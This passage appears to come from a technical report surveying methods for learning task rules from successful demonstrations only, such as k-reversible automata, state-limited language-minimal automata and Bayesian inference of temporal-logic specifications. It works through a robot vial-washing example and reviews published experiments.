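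Suppose the true language is k-reversible for the chosen $k$ and the learner always guesses this smallest language. The guess never goes beyond the true language, because it is the intersection of all k-reversible languages that contain the observed traces, and the true language is one of them. Each k-reversible language has a characteristic set, which is a finite set of its traces such that every k-reversible language containing them contains the whole language. Once the learner has seen those traces, its guess equals the true language and never changes again. For the vial rule and $k=1$, the characteristic set is *wfh* and *wwfh*.

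Elsewhere in this report, "conservative" describes cautious behaviour, but in inductive inference a conservative learner changes its guess only when an example contradicts it. Lange and Zeugmann proved that there are identifiable classes that no such learner can identify, since a learner must sometimes guess too large a language before reaching the right one.

### The merging rules on two demonstrations

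Angluin's algorithm also merges states of the prefix tree, but only where the definition of k-reversibility requires it, whereas the programs described earlier merge unless a recorded failure forbids it. Berwick and Pilato (1987), in *Learning Syntax by Automata Induction*, give the rules as follows, where a k-leader of a state is the last $k$ events on some path into it. Merge two states if

- a single state has arrows to both for the same event, or
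- they have a k-leader in common and either both accept, or both have an arrow for the same event to the same state.

The learner repeats this until neither rule applies. The result accepts the smallest k-reversible language that contains the examples, so the order of the examples doesn't matter. The computing time grows at worst in proportion to $k$ times the cube of the number of examples, so the learner doesn't need a SAT solver.

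The technician's two demonstrations, *wfh* and *wwfh*, give the seven-state prefix tree. With $k=1$, the learner works back from the ends of the traces.

1. The states for *wfh* and *wwfh* both accept, and *h* is the last event into each. They merge.
2. The states for *wf* and *wwf* now both have a heating arrow to the merged state, and *f* is the last event into each. They merge.
3. The states for *w* and *ww* both have a filling arrow to the state from step 2, and *w* is the last event into each. They merge, and the second wash becomes a loop.
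4. The start and the washed state both have a washing arrow to the washed state. But no event leads into the start, so it has no 1-leader. They stay apart, and the merging ends.

The result is the four-state automaton for the true rule, and the learner has found it from two successes and no failures.

With $k=0$, the first three merges are the same, but step 4 merges the start with the washed state because every state has the same empty 0-leader. Washing becomes a loop at the start, so the automaton accepts any number of washes, including none, before *fh*.

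With $k=2$, the first two merges happen because both accepting states have *fh* as their last two events and both filled states have *wf*. The third merge does not, because only one event leads into the state for *w*. The resulting five-state automaton accepts exactly the two demonstrations.

| $k$ | States | Accepted traces | Verdict on *fh* | Agent's preferred plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | any number of washes, then *fh* | accepts | *fh* |
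| 1 | 4 | one or more washes, then *fh* | rejects | *wfh* |
| 2 | 5 | *wfh* and *wwfh* only | rejects | *wfh* |

The last column uses the same step count and discount as the earlier table of four rules. Under the automaton for $k=0$, *fh* is one step shorter than *wfh*, so the robot skips the wash. It heats an unwashed vial even though its automaton is the most specific one that the class permits, so the class of languages limits how much caution we gain by choosing the most specific automaton.

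Oddly, the demonstration with two washes leads the learner to drop washing. Because *wwfh* succeeded, *wfh* can finish the task after one wash, and it can also finish the task from the start. With $k=0$, two histories that share one finish must share every finish. Since *fh* completes the task after one wash, it must also complete it after none. If the technician had shown only *wfh*, the learner would have accepted only *wfh*.

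Berwick and Pilato describe inference with a higher $k$ as more conservative, meaning it is less likely to accept what it should not. It also requires more demonstrations. With $k=2$, a third demonstration, *wwwfh*, is enough to learn the true rule, because the histories *ww* and *www* then share their last two events and the finish *fh*. In general, the learner needs $k+1$ demonstrations of the vial task, with one wash, two washes and so on up to $k+1$.

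### English auxiliary verbs

Learning k-reversible languages would be of little use if ordinary sequences were rarely k-reversible for a small $k$. Berwick and Pilato studied one natural case, English auxiliary verb sequences. They first reported their work in *Reversible Automata and Induction of the English Auxiliary System* (1985) and gave the details in 1987.

They listed 92 versions of one sentence, from "Judy gives bread" to "Judy would have been being given bread". The list covers the standard combinations of tense, aspect and voice in the third person singular, including forms with "do" and with nine modal verbs such as "can" and "should", but leaves out negatives. The learner received only strings of words, with no grammatical labels.

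To find the right $k$, Berwick and Pilato treated every sentence outside their list of 92 as wrong and raised $k$ from 0 until the automaton produced exactly those 92. With $k=0$, it contained loops and generated infinitely many wrong sentences. For example, "Judy has" and "Judy is" can both continue with "given bread", so they must share every continuation, and "Judy is giving bread" leads to "Judy has giving bread". The automaton for $k=1$ was correct. There, "Judy has" and "Judy is" need not share every continuation, because their last words differ.

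They then asked how few of the sentences a learner needs to recover the rest. With $k=1$, 48 of the 92 were enough. With $k=2$ it needed 76, and with $k=3$ or more it needed all 92. Many of the sentences the learner can do without are rare forms. For example, "Judy has been" and "Judy could have been" end in the same word, and both can continue with "given bread". "Judy has been" can also continue with "being given bread", so the 1-reversible learner accepts "Judy could have been being given bread" even if that sentence was not in its sample.

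The figure of 48 sentences is a best case, because Berwick and Pilato worked backwards from the complete language to a smallest sufficient set of examples. A learner given sentences in random order would usually need more. Berwick and Pilato also used the complete list to choose $k$, which amounts to having negative examples. Any finite list is k-reversible once $k$ is as large as its longest sentence, because two different histories can then no longer share their last $k$ words. The important result is therefore that $k=1$ was enough, which they could not have known in advance.

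Their other corpus was harder, with 735 sequences of words that can come before a noun, such as "these very oldest two hundred very big deer". With $k=0$, the automaton had three states and lumped together words like "a", "all", "no" and "these". With $k=1$, it had 33 states and still accepted "a score of all deer", because a learner that compares only the last word can't detect that "score" and "all" don't go together when "of" stands between them. With $k=2$, it had 81 states and was correct for the corpus, and 359 of the 735 sequences were enough to learn it.

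Berwick and Pilato called these results tentative. They believed that English allows several thousand such sequences, and that some of the 81 states only reflected gaps in their sample. Such gaps can also make $k$ too large, because the procedure counts a correct phrase missing from the corpus as wrong and may raise $k$ to exclude it. The learner then generalizes less than it should.

### When the task is not k-reversible

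A real task may not be $k$-reversible for the chosen $k$, and the learner is guaranteed never to accept too much only if the task is. If $k$ is too small, the learner's guess grows beyond the true language, and no successful run will contradict it. Preferring the most specific language was supposed to prevent this mistake, which the vial robot makes with $k=0$.

One reply is to risk choosing too large a $k$ rather than too small a one. Every k-reversible language is also reversible for all larger values of $k$, so a learner with too large a $k$ still arrives at the right language. It needs more examples, as it did with the vial and the auxiliary verbs. For a robot that can break things, this seems the better mistake, though with a very large $k$ the learner just returns the prefix tree.

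The learner can't work out $k$ from successes alone, so the value has to come from elsewhere. Every finite language is k-reversible for some $k$, and so are some infinite ones, such as the vial rule. Gold's theorem therefore applies to the class of all languages that are k-reversible for some $k$, and no learner can identify that class from successes alone.

Angluin's method can use recorded failures to choose $k$, trying $k=0$, 1, 2 and so on until the automaton accepts none of them. In the vial record, the $k=0$ automaton accepts only one of the seven failures, *fh*. That rules out $k=0$, and $k=1$ gives the true rule. Without *fh*, the method would stop at $k=0$ and the robot would no longer wash its vials.

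Berwick and Pilato suggest that a learner that sees only successes could also assume that a sequence is wrong, and raise $k$, if the automaton accepts it but it has not turned up after a long time. They think children may do something like this with the words before a noun. For the vial, this means treating *fh* as forbidden because the technician has never done it. That would work here, but the learner would have the same reason to forbid a fourth wash if the technician never washes a vial more than three times.

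Someone who knows the subject can also divide the examples so that a small $k$ is enough for each part. Berwick and Pilato used their knowledge of grammar to set aside the forms with "do" and the rare "be being" forms, and taught active and passive sentences separately. The learner could then use $k=0$ without accepting anything wrong, and needed 18 of 44 active sentences and 14 of 22 passive ones. Dividing the examples doesn't always work, though. Even without the phrases containing "of", the noun corpus was only nearly 1-reversible, which they found was not good enough.

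Some tasks are not k-reversible for any $k$. The vial task becomes one of them if the log includes the pause *p*, which may occur any number of times before the fill. Suppose the technician correctly demonstrates *pwfh*, *wpwfh* and *wpfh*. With $k=1$, the histories *p* and *wp* must share every finish, because they end in the same event and share the finish *wfh*. Since *fh* is a finish for *wp*, the learner also accepts *pfh*, in which nobody washes the vial. A larger $k$ fails in the same way when the demonstrations have $k$ pauses in place of one, because the last $k$ events then don't show whether the vial is clean.

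Deleting the pauses from the log before learning restores the 1-reversible rule, but someone must first decide that pauses don't matter. If they do matter, for example because a long pause lets the vial dry out, the learner can't discover this from the edited log.

An alternative is to learn a $k$-testable language, in which a trace's membership depends only on how it begins, how it ends and which runs of $k$ consecutive events it contains. *Learning Unions of k-Testable Languages* (2018) gives the standard proof that a learner can identify these languages by always guessing the smallest one that contains the examples. The guesses never shrink, they stay inside the true language, and for a given $k$ they can grow only finitely often. From the two vial demonstrations, $k = 2$ gives the true rule, while $k = 3$ gives just the two demonstrations. Somebody therefore still has to choose how cautious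 the learner should be, and a pause hides the wash here too.

Other classes resemble Angluin's more closely. Sempere (2006), in *Learning Reversible Languages with Terminal Distinguishability*, compares the shorter segments that occur within the last $k$ events instead of requiring those events to match exactly. A modified merging algorithm still finds the smallest language of the new class that contains the examples, in polynomial time. Latteux, Lemay and colleagues (2006), in *Identification of biRFSA languages*, relax the condition that two histories in a 0-reversible language have either all their finishes in common or none. They obtain larger identifiable classes that include all the 0-reversible languages.

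Latteux and colleagues also show that such an extension can easily go too far. The full family they start from is not identifiable, and neither are several of its natural subfamilies. One of these contains the language of all traces and, for every $n$, the language of all traces with at most $n$ events. Any finite set of examples fits inside one of the limited languages, so the unlimited one has no telltale. If a learner that sees only successes guesses the unlimited language when the true one has a limit, no later example can correct it.

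## Limiting the states and then accepting as little as possible

Limiting the number of states also restricts a learner that sees only successes, and it requires no assumption about which histories can be completed in the same ways. The learner considers every automaton with at most $n$ states that accepts all the demonstrations and picks a language-minimal one, meaning that no other candidate's language is a proper subset of its language.

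Each criterion makes up for the other's weakness. The limit on states keeps the learner from memorizing a long record, and the preference for a small language keeps it from accepting everything.

In *Inferring DFA without Negative Examples* (2019), Avellaneda and Petrenko proposed limiting the number of states and then choosing a deterministic finite automaton (DFA) that accepts as little as possible. They describe the restricted problem as identifiable in the limit, in Gold's sense. This is compatible with Gold's theorem because only finitely many languages have an automaton with at most $n$ states. If the true language is one of them, each successful trace that appears as an example rules out the candidates that lack it. After finitely many examples, every remaining candidate contains the whole true language, and the true language is the smallest of these.

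The guarantee holds only if $n$ states are enough to express the true rule. These papers use a strict definition of an automaton that counts the trap state for failed traces, so the true vial rule has five states.

### Asking a solver for a smaller language

Roy, Gaglione and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Interpretable Temporal Properties from Positive Examples Only*, find a language-minimal automaton by starting from the automaton that accepts everything and shrinking its language step by step. At each step, they give a SAT solver a formula that has a solution exactly when some automaton

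- has at most $n$ states,
- accepts every demonstration,
- accepts nothing that the current automaton rejects, and
- rejects at least one trace that the current automaton accepts.

If the solver finds a solution, the automaton it describes replaces the current one. If no solution exists, no candidate has a smaller language, so the current automaton is language-minimal. The formula only has to check the last condition on traces of up to $n^2$ events, which are long enough to reveal any difference between automata of this size.

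With the two demonstrations *wfh* and *wwfh* and a limit of five states, the solver might go through these automata:

| Step | Rule the automaton encodes | States | Accepted traces of at most 8 events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Accept everything | 1 | 9,841 |
| 1 | Any trace that ends in *h* | 2 | 3,280 |
| 2 | Any trace that ends in *fh* | 3 | 1,093 |
| 3 | Any number of washes, even none, then *fh* | 4 | 7 |
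| 4 | One or more washes, then *fh* | 5 | 6 |

The last automaton is the true rule. To accept fewer traces, the learner would have to reject a trace with three or more washes. The automaton would then need separate states for one wash and two washes, which makes six states in all.

The solver could also have found the rule "*wfh* and *wwfh*, repeated any number of times", which also needs five states. This automaton saves a state by using the start as its accepting state, so it accepts the empty trace and traces such as *wfhwfh*. It rejects a third consecutive wash. The true rule accepts *wwwfh* but not the empty trace, so neither language contains the other, and both are language-minimal. Roy and colleagues acknowledge that several answers can exist. Their program returns one, and they leave finding all of them to future work.

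Avellaneda and Petrenko had used a different search, which generates its own negative examples. When their program finds that a candidate automaton isn't language-minimal, it takes a trace that shows this, adds it to a list of traces to reject, and looks for a new automaton that rejects every trace on the list. Roy and colleagues point out that the new automaton often doesn't have a smaller language than the previous one, so the search visits many automata unnecessarily.

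They compared the two methods on 28 random automata with 2 to 10 states, each represented by 1,000 accepted traces. Their method needed about a seventh as many steps on average but took about the same time (the average ratio was 1.09), presumably because each of its solver queries is harder.

### How often a minimal answer still accepts too much

Those tests measured speed and did not check whether the learned automaton matched the one that had produced the traces. Roy and colleagues made this kind of comparison for a second type of model, formulas in linear temporal logic, which describe a trace with terms like "always", "eventually" and "until". They took 12 formulas that engineers commonly use, generated 10,000 traces from each, and learned a formula of limited size from the traces alone.

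The faster method learned a formula at least as specific as the true one in only 5 of the 12 cases. A method based on invented failures did so in 3. In the other cases, the program either did not finish or learned a formula that allowed at least one trace the true formula forbids.

This is weaker evidence against language-minimal learning than it seems. The faster method considered only differences that show up within eight events, so its answers are not guaranteed to be minimal. Some of the 12 formulas may also have exceeded the size limit of ten. But a designer with a real task faces the same two problems, and both lead to accepting too much.

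Roy and colleagues want to explain systems to people, and an imperfect rule can still be useful for that. Their method learned from simulated drone flights that the drone either always glides or never does, and that a change in yaw always comes with a change in roll. A person can judge whether such a rule is plausible, but a robot that uses it as its reward would act on it without that check.

### Counting accepted traces

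Two languages can't always be ranked by inclusion, so Bordais and Neider count the traces of at most $2n-2$ events that each candidate accepts and choose the candidate with the lowest count.

An automaton with the lowest score is language-minimal. Suppose another candidate had a strictly smaller language. The two automata would disagree on some trace of at most $2n-2$ events, by a slightly tighter form of the bound in Xu and colleagues' proof. The smaller language would lack that trace and contain no traces outside the larger one, so the other candidate would have a lower score, which is a contradiction.

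The score is easy to compute even when it is huge. Let $N(q,m)$ be the number of traces of $m$ events that end in state $q$, and let $d(q',q)$ be the number of events that lead from $q'$ to $q$. Then

$$N(q,m+1)=\sum_{q'} N(q',m)\cdot d(q',q).$$

The computation starts from the empty trace, which ends in the start state. The score is the sum of $N(q,m)$ over all accepting states and all lengths up to $2n-2$. A deterministic automaton takes each trace to exactly one state, so the sum counts no trace twice.

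For the vial with $n=5$, the count covers traces of up to 8 events. The rule "one or more washes, then *fh*" accepts 6 of these, from *wfh* to the trace with six washes. The repetition rule accepts 7: the empty trace, the two demonstrations and the four ways to join two demonstrations. Every other candidate also accepts at least 7, so the true rule is chosen because it accepts the fewest.

The score also allows a faster search in theory. The learner can use a solver to check whether any candidate scores at most a given number, halving the remaining range with each call. With 9,841 traces of at most 8 events, 14 solver calls are enough. For Roy and colleagues' method, the best known bound on the number of calls grows exponentially with $n$.

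Bordais and Neider prove that each of these questions is NP-complete. Checking a proposed automaton is easy, because the learner only has to run the demonstrations through it and compute its score. To show that finding one is hard, they translate a logical formula into a set of demonstrations, a limit on states and a limit on extra accepted traces. An automaton within both limits exists exactly when the formula has a solution. Merging certain histories would make the automaton accept too many extra traces, and keeping certain others apart would require too many states. The result concerns the lowest score, so finding some language-minimal automaton could still be easier.

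### Where word counting loses

Bordais and Neider wrote the problem as an integer linear program, in which a solver minimizes a sum subject to inequalities. On the same 28 samples that Roy and colleagues had used, the new method was much slower than theirs at a limit of four states, and the results at six states were not much better.

One reason they give is that the older method's theoretical weakness didn't show up, since it took at most about 20 steps. A second is that integer programming may suit these problems less well than SAT solving, and a third is that finding the lowest score may be much harder than finding any language-minimal automaton. They suggest testing the second explanation by running the halving search with a SAT solver, but they have not done so.

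The count was more useful for finding a better starting point. Their second program generates random tables of arrows and marks as accepting only the states where a demonstration ends, which is the smallest possible choice for a given table. It then changes one arrow at a time as long as the score improves, and passes the best automaton it finds to Roy and colleagues' method, which starts from it instead of from an automaton that accepts everything.

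They tried this on the ten samples that had taken the older method at least 500 seconds. The combination was clearly faster on three, including the time for the random search. Excluding the search time, the older method ran much faster from the new starting point on five samples. It gained nothing on the other five and was slower on one. The benefit seems to depend on whether the random search happens to find an automaton with a very low score.

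### What the limit does to the vial

The next table uses the same two traces as demonstrations throughout and changes only the limit. Each of the six rules is language-minimal at its limit. The last column uses the step count and discount from the earlier tables and assumes that the robot earns its reward when it reaches an accepting state.

| Limit $n$ | Rule the automaton encodes | Accepted traces of at most $2n-2$ events | Preferred plan |
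|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Any number of washes, even none, then *fh* | 5 | *fh* |
| 4 | One or more washes, then *fh*, all repeated any number of times | 6 | *wfh* |
| 4 | Any number of rounds of washing and filling, even none, then *h* | 8 | *h* |
| 5 | One or more washes, then *fh* | 6 | *wfh* |
| 5 | *wfh* and *wwfh*, repeated any number of times | 7 | *wfh* |
| 6 | Exactly *wfh* or *wwfh* | 2 | *wfh* |

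With six states, the learner returns an automaton that accepts only the two demonstrations, and the robot gives up after a third wash. With five, it finds the true rule if it counts traces, and may find the repetition rule if it doesn't. Four states are too few for the true rule, and every candidate that accepts the demonstrations also accepts a wrong trace.

At $n=4$, choosing by the count gives the worse of the first two rules. The first rule accepts one trace fewer than the second, but it lets the robot heat an unwashed vial. The second rule keeps the washing step, though it also accepts the empty trace and repeated rounds of the task, which are harmless if an episode ends at the first success. The count weights all traces equally, even though accepting one wrong trace can do more harm than accepting another.

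### Choosing the limit

Avellaneda and Petrenko say that the maximum number of states determines the "degree of approximation". Roy and colleagues contrast their work with a reinforcement-learning method by Hasanbeig and colleagues, in which the user sets parameters that control how far the automaton generalizes. But the bound $n$ is such a parameter too, and it controls how conservative the learner is, much as $k$ does for reversible languages.

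As with $k$, further demonstrations never correct a value of $n$ that is too small. For example, all three rules at $n=4$ contain the true rule. If $n$ is too large, the learner accepts too little until memorizing the demonstrations takes more than $n$ states. Suppose the technician also demonstrates *wwwfh*. Memorizing three demonstrations takes seven states, so a learner with a limit of six has to generalize. The true rule accepts 8 traces of at most ten events, while accepting repetitions of the three demonstrations would admit 17, so the learner now selects the true rule. With a limit of ten, the learner could memorize six demonstrations before it had to generalize.

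A designer who knows the task can estimate $n$ by counting the stages that the robot has to tell apart. For the vial, these are nothing done, washed, filled and finished, plus one state for failure. But the stages of a task are often only implicit, and if the designer misses one, the limit is too small. Adding a few spare states protects against this but requires more demonstrations.

Recorded failures can also set the limit. The learner raises $n$ from 1 until its automaton accepts none of them, as Angluin's method does with $k$. On the nine-trace vial record, this works if the learner counts traces. The winner at four states accepts the recorded failure *fh*, and the winner at five accepts no recorded failures. If the learner instead takes any language-minimal automaton, it may stop too early, because the third rule at $n=4$ rejects all seven failures but still rewards heating an empty,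 unwashed vial. Even with counting, the learner would stop at four states or sooner if the record lacked *fh*.

Roy and colleagues' program also tries the sizes in order, from one state up to $n$. They do this to save time, but it would also give a person a series of automata to compare. Choosing between the rules for $n=4$ and $n=5$ is easy for anyone who knows that vials need washing. With a limit of eight or ten states and dozens of kinds of event, each automaton would be much harder to read.

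### Barring short sequences nobody has seen

Jeppu, Melham and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Concise Models from Long Execution Traces*, control generalization more directly. They look for the smallest automaton that produces no short sequence of events missing from the record. Their records are logs of computer hardware and software. Their automata have no rejecting states apart from the trap, so they describe what can happen.

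1. The learner cuts the log into overlapping segments of three events and keeps one copy of each.
2. A program checker looks for an automaton with $N$ states, starting from $N=1$, that contains every segment.
3. If it finds one, the learner lists all sequences of $l$ events that the automaton can produce. If some of them never occur in the log, it forbids them and returns to step 2.
4. If no automaton with $N$ states is left, the learner adds a state.

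With a larger length $l$, the automaton stays closer to the log and generalizes less. Jeppu and colleagues chose $l=2$ to keep the search manageable without generalizing too far.

In the two vial demonstrations, the adjacent pairs are *ww*, *wf* and *fh*. The ban therefore excludes *wh*, which heats an empty vial, and *fwh*, which contains both *fw* and *wh*. It allows a third wash, which only repeats *ww*. The ban thus blocks two of the unseen orderings that could do damage and permits the harmless one, without recorded failures or a limit on states.

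But the only pair in *fh* occurs in the demonstrations, so the ban allows it. The smallest automaton that obeys the ban has three states, not counting the trap, and a loop for washing at its start state. It accepts *fh* after any number of washes, even none, so the robot skips the wash. The $k$-testable learner also used pairs but avoided this mistake because it checks how a trace begins. Jeppu and colleagues' learner could do the same if every episode opened with a special start event, since no demonstration has a fill directly after the start. This works because the vial is washed right before it is filled. If other steps came between the wash and the fill, a ban on pairs could not detect a missing wash.

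The method produced much smaller automata than a standard state-merging program. Its automaton had 7 states instead of 91 on a log of 259 events from an emulated USB device, and 4 instead of 377 on a log of a simple counter. State merging was faster on the four shorter logs, taking 35 seconds on the USB log while the new method took about an hour. On the two longest logs, with more than 20,000 events each, state merging produced no model after about five hours, while the new method took about 70 minutes on one and an hour on the other.

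Jeppu and colleagues compared one learned automaton with Intel's official diagram of how a USB controller manages its device slots. The automaton resembled the diagram but lacked some of its arrows, either because the emulator did not implement those steps or because the test program never triggered them. These gaps help engineers see which behaviour their tests have missed, but they would rule out steps that the task allows for a robot that treats a missing arrow as failure.

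## Preferring restrictive rules by probability, and acting on several candidates at once

Most of the learners described so far treat the record as a set of traces, so ten demonstrations of *wfh* count the same as one. But if none of the ten is *fwh* or *wh*, that is some evidence against those orderings, much as Berwick and Pilato suggested for sequences that never appear. A learner that works with probabilities can use this evidence. It can also keep several candidate automata, each with a probability, and the agent can take all of them into account when it plans.

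### Why repetition favours a restrictive rule

Suppose the technician picks each demonstration at random from the traces of at most eight events that the true rule accepts. Three rules from the opening table then give *wfh* different probabilities. The true rule accepts 6 such traces, so it gives *wfh* a probability of 1 in 6. The either-order rule also accepts *fwh*, for a total of 7 traces, so it gives 1 in 7. The optional-fill rule accepts 13, so it gives 1 in 13.

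By Bayes' theorem, a rule's probability after the demonstrations is proportional to its probability beforehand (the prior) times the probability of the demonstrations under that rule (the likelihood). If the three rules start with equal probabilities, those probabilities change as follows.

| Demonstrations | True rule | Either-order rule | Optional-fill rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
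| 2 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 10 | 82% | 18% | 0.04% |

Under the size principle, which Joshua Tenenbaum described in work on how people learn concepts, when two rules both fit the examples, the more restrictive one makes them more likely. With equal priors, choosing the more probable rule gives the same result as Bordais and Neider's count of accepted traces. However, the restrictive rule's advantage grows with every demonstration, and a strong prior for a looser rule can outweigh that advantage for a while.

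The argument assumes that the technician chooses freely among acceptable traces, but people often follow habits. Ten copies of *wfh* favour the rule "exactly *wfh*" over the true rule by a factor of $6^{10}$, about 60 million to one, although the technician may simply always work the same way. A robot with that rule would give up after a second wash.

### Counting clauses instead of traces

Shah, Kamath and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian Inference of Temporal Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, built a learner on the size principle. Its candidates are formulas in linear temporal logic, and each formula joins clauses of three kinds with "and":

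- something must always hold, such as keeping clear of an obstacle;
- a step must eventually happen;
- one step must not happen until another has.

The second and third kinds can be conditional. For example, a dessert spoon has to go on the table only if the menu includes dessert. The designer supplies the possible steps, constraints and conditions, and the learner works out which clauses belong to the task.

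The true probability of a demonstration depends on the surroundings and on the person's habits, which the learner doesn't know. Shah and colleagues replace it with a rough substitute. A formula with $N$ clauses has $2^N$ combinations of true and false clauses, and they treat all of these as equally likely. Only one combination satisfies the formula. So if a demonstration satisfies both $\varphi_1$ and $\varphi_2$,

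$$\frac{P(\text{demonstration}\mid\varphi_1)}{P(\text{demonstration}\mid\varphi_2)}=\frac{2^{N_1}}{2^{N_2}}.$$

Each satisfying demonstration therefore doubles the odds for every extra clause.

A strict vial formula has six clauses. The robot must wash, fill and heat the vial, and it must wash before filling, wash before heating, and fill before heating. A looser formula drops the two clauses about when to wash, so the robot could wash the vial even after heating it. Because of those two extra clauses, each demonstration of *wfh* multiplies the strict formula's odds against the looser one by 4. Ten demonstrations multiply them by $4^{10}$, or 1,048,576. If the learner initially considered the looser formula a thousand times as likely, five demonstrations would make the two about equally likely, and ten would make the strict one about a thousand times as likely.

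These odds are too high, because "wash before heat" follows from the other two ordering clauses and adds no restriction. If each step happens once and the fill comes before the heating, three orders are possible, and the strict formula allows one. Counting orders therefore gives a factor of 3 per demonstration, or only $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ over ten demonstrations. The overestimate grows with task length, because Shah and colleagues include a clause for every pair of steps in a chain. A complete order of eight steps has 28 ordering clauses, which gives a factor of about 268 million per demonstration, but eight steps have only 40,320 possible orders.

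A demonstration that violates a formula doesn't rule the formula out, since people make mistakes. Shah and colleagues set the penalty so that one violation cancels the support of four demonstrations that comply. *Supervised Bayesian specification inference from demonstrations* (Shah, Kamath and colleagues, 2023) extends the method to learn from labelled failures too. A failure counts heavily against any formula that accepts it, but if two formulas both reject it, it barely changes the odds between them, by a factor of 0.95 for six clauses against four. The evidence for stricter formulas therefore comes almost entirely from successes.

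### Tests on waypoints and dinner tables

In the first simulated task, an agent had to visit four places in a fixed order while avoiding threats at random positions. Shah and colleagues compared their likelihood, which measures a formula's restrictiveness by counting clauses, with one that ignores restrictiveness and gives a demonstration the same probability under every formula it satisfies. Their likelihood was better at recovering the complete rule. The other put more probability on simple formulas that fitted every demonstration but ruled out little.

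The opposite risk is that a learner favoring restrictive rules infers orderings the task doesn't require. Shah and colleagues tested this in 2023 with five places that the agent could visit in any order. With ten or more demonstrations, the most probable formula was the true one under either of two priors. This is expected if the demonstrations visit the places in random order, because a given pair then appears in the same order in all ten with a probability of 1 in 512. The five places form ten pairs, so the chance that this happens for any of them is at most about 2%.

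The researchers recorded 71 demonstrations of people setting a dinner table with eight pieces of tableware, where the only required order was large plate, small plate, bowl. With a prior that allows separate chains of steps, the true formula was always among the five most probable. With a prior that favors longer chains, the most probable formula after all 71 demonstrations also required placing the fork before the spoon. Only four demonstrations broke this rule. Each of them counted four times as much as a demonstration that followed it, so together they offset about sixteen of the other 67, and the method treated a common habit as part of the task.

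A third test used 24 simulated air-combat exercises with three mission objectives. When the researchers trained only on successful missions, a neural network classified every mission as a success, while the most probable formulas identified 63%, 100% and 63% of the failures on the three objectives. The sample is small, but the result supports the claim that a system can learn what to reject from successes alone.

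### An extra ordering that the robot cannot carry out

Both versions of the work classify an inferred ordering as "extra" if it isn't part of the true rule and doesn't reverse any part of it. Shah and colleagues write that extra orders "over-constrain the problem, but do not induce incorrect behaviors". This is right for the fork and the spoon, because the robot may take a longer path by putting the fork down first, but the table is still set correctly.

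Now suppose the vial also needs a label at some point before heating, and the technician always labels it before filling, so the learner adds the rule "label before fill". The lab then moves the robot to a conveyor that passes the sink, the filling station, the labeller and the hotplate in that order and never runs backwards. The robot can still do everything the task requires, but it cannot satisfy the learned formula. It gets no reward for finishing a good vial, so it has no incentive to finish one. The remark holds only where the robot can still follow at least one order that the learned rule allows.

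The ordering clause also requires labelling, because in this logic "no filling until labelling" is true only if labelling eventually happens. If the technician labelled vials only out of habit, the clause makes that habit compulsory, and an empty label roll stops all vial preparation. A condition such as "labels are available" would switch the clause off when the roll is empty, but only if the designer thought to include it.

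*Maximally Permissive Reward Machines* (2024) takes the opposite approach and builds a reward machine from every partial-order plan for a task, where a partial-order plan fixes only some of the order of its steps. The paper proves that an agent using this machine can learn a policy that is optimal for the task as the planning model describes it. The method needs this model to know what each step requires and achieves, and a learner that has only demonstrations lacks that information.

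### Planning for several candidates

If two rules remain plausible, the agent can often satisfy both. *Planning with Uncertain Specifications (PUnS)* (Shah, Li and Shah, 2020) starts from a probability distribution over formulas and defines four ways for an agent to satisfy it. A trace scores 1 for each formula it satisfies and −1 for each it doesn't.

- **Most likely:** use only the score for the most probable formula.
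- **Maximum coverage:** add up the scores for all formulas, each with equal weight.
- **Minimum regret:** add up the scores, each weighted by the formula's probability.
- **Chance-constrained:** choose a tolerated risk $\delta$, keep the most probable formulas until their probabilities add up to at least $1-\delta$, and add up the weighted scores for those.

The same criteria work for automata. Suppose the vial learner has a prior that favours short rules and ends up with probabilities of 0.5 for the optional-fill rule, 0.3 for the true rule and 0.2 for the either-order rule. All three accept *wfh*. Only the optional-fill rule accepts *wh*, and only the either-order rule accepts *fwh*. The last column again uses one step per event and $\gamma=0.9$.

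| Criterion | Score of *wfh* | Score of *wh* | Score of *fwh* | Preferred plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely | 1 | 1 | −1 | *wh* |
| Maximum coverage | 3 | −1 | −1 | *wfh* |
| Minimum regret | 1 | 0 | −0.6 | *wfh* |
| Chance-constrained, $\delta=0.2$ | 0.8 | 0.2 | −0.8 | *wfh* |
| Chance-constrained, $\delta=0.5$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | *wh* |

An agent that follows the most probable rule heats an empty vial to save a step. With $\delta=0.2$, the agent drops the either-order rule and still behaves well, because the true rule alone excludes *wh*. With $\delta=0.5$, only the optional-fill rule is left.

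Minimum regret makes the agent conservative here without making any single automaton restrictive. The agent follows *wfh* because no candidate rejects it. But if the optional-fill rule has probability $p$, then *wh* scores $2p-1$ and finishes one step sooner, so with $\gamma=0.9$ the agent prefers *wh* once $p$ exceeds 0.95.

Shah and colleagues used the dinner-table data for their main experiment. After 30 demonstrations, the learner had 25 candidate formulas, and the true one was the fourth most probable. They trained an agent under each of three criteria and ran each policy 20,000 times in simulation. The eight objects can be placed in 6,720 correct orders.

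| Criterion | Formulas used | States of the combined machine | Different orders tried | Runs that broke a true constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum regret | 25 | 3,025 | 1,962 | 3 |
| Chance-constrained, $\delta=0.1$ | 4 | 449 | 4,253 | 5 |
| Chance-constrained, $\delta=0.3$ | 3 | 353 | 4,882 | 13 |
| Most likely | 1 | 193 | 10,215 | 10,080 |

The most probable formula lacked one of the true ordering constraints, and the agent that followed it made mistakes in half its runs. On a real robot arm, 8 of its 20 runs broke a constraint, while the other policies broke none. With $\delta=0.3$, the agent used three formulas, which did not include the true one because that ranked fourth. This agent still made a mistake in fewer than one run in a thousand, presumably because the three formulas together contained the constraints that mattered.

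Shah and colleagues describe the result as a trade-off between computation, risk and creativity, by which they mean the number of different orders the agent finds. The minimum-regret agent used fewer than a third of the correct orders. Having several orders available matters when something blocks the usual one, as on the conveyor.

### Asking the teacher

An agent that holds several candidates can also use their disagreements to choose what to ask. In Shah, Wadhwania and Shah (2020), *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks*, the robot first watches two demonstrations, then performs a trace of its own, which the teacher labels acceptable or unacceptable.

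The robot asks about the trace whose acceptability is least certain. The probability that a trace is acceptable is the total probability of the candidates that accept it. This equals $(1+J)/2$, where $J$ is the trace's minimum-regret score, so the least certain trace is the one with a score closest to zero. The robot temporarily changes its rewards to earn 1 for producing that trace, and learns a policy that does so.

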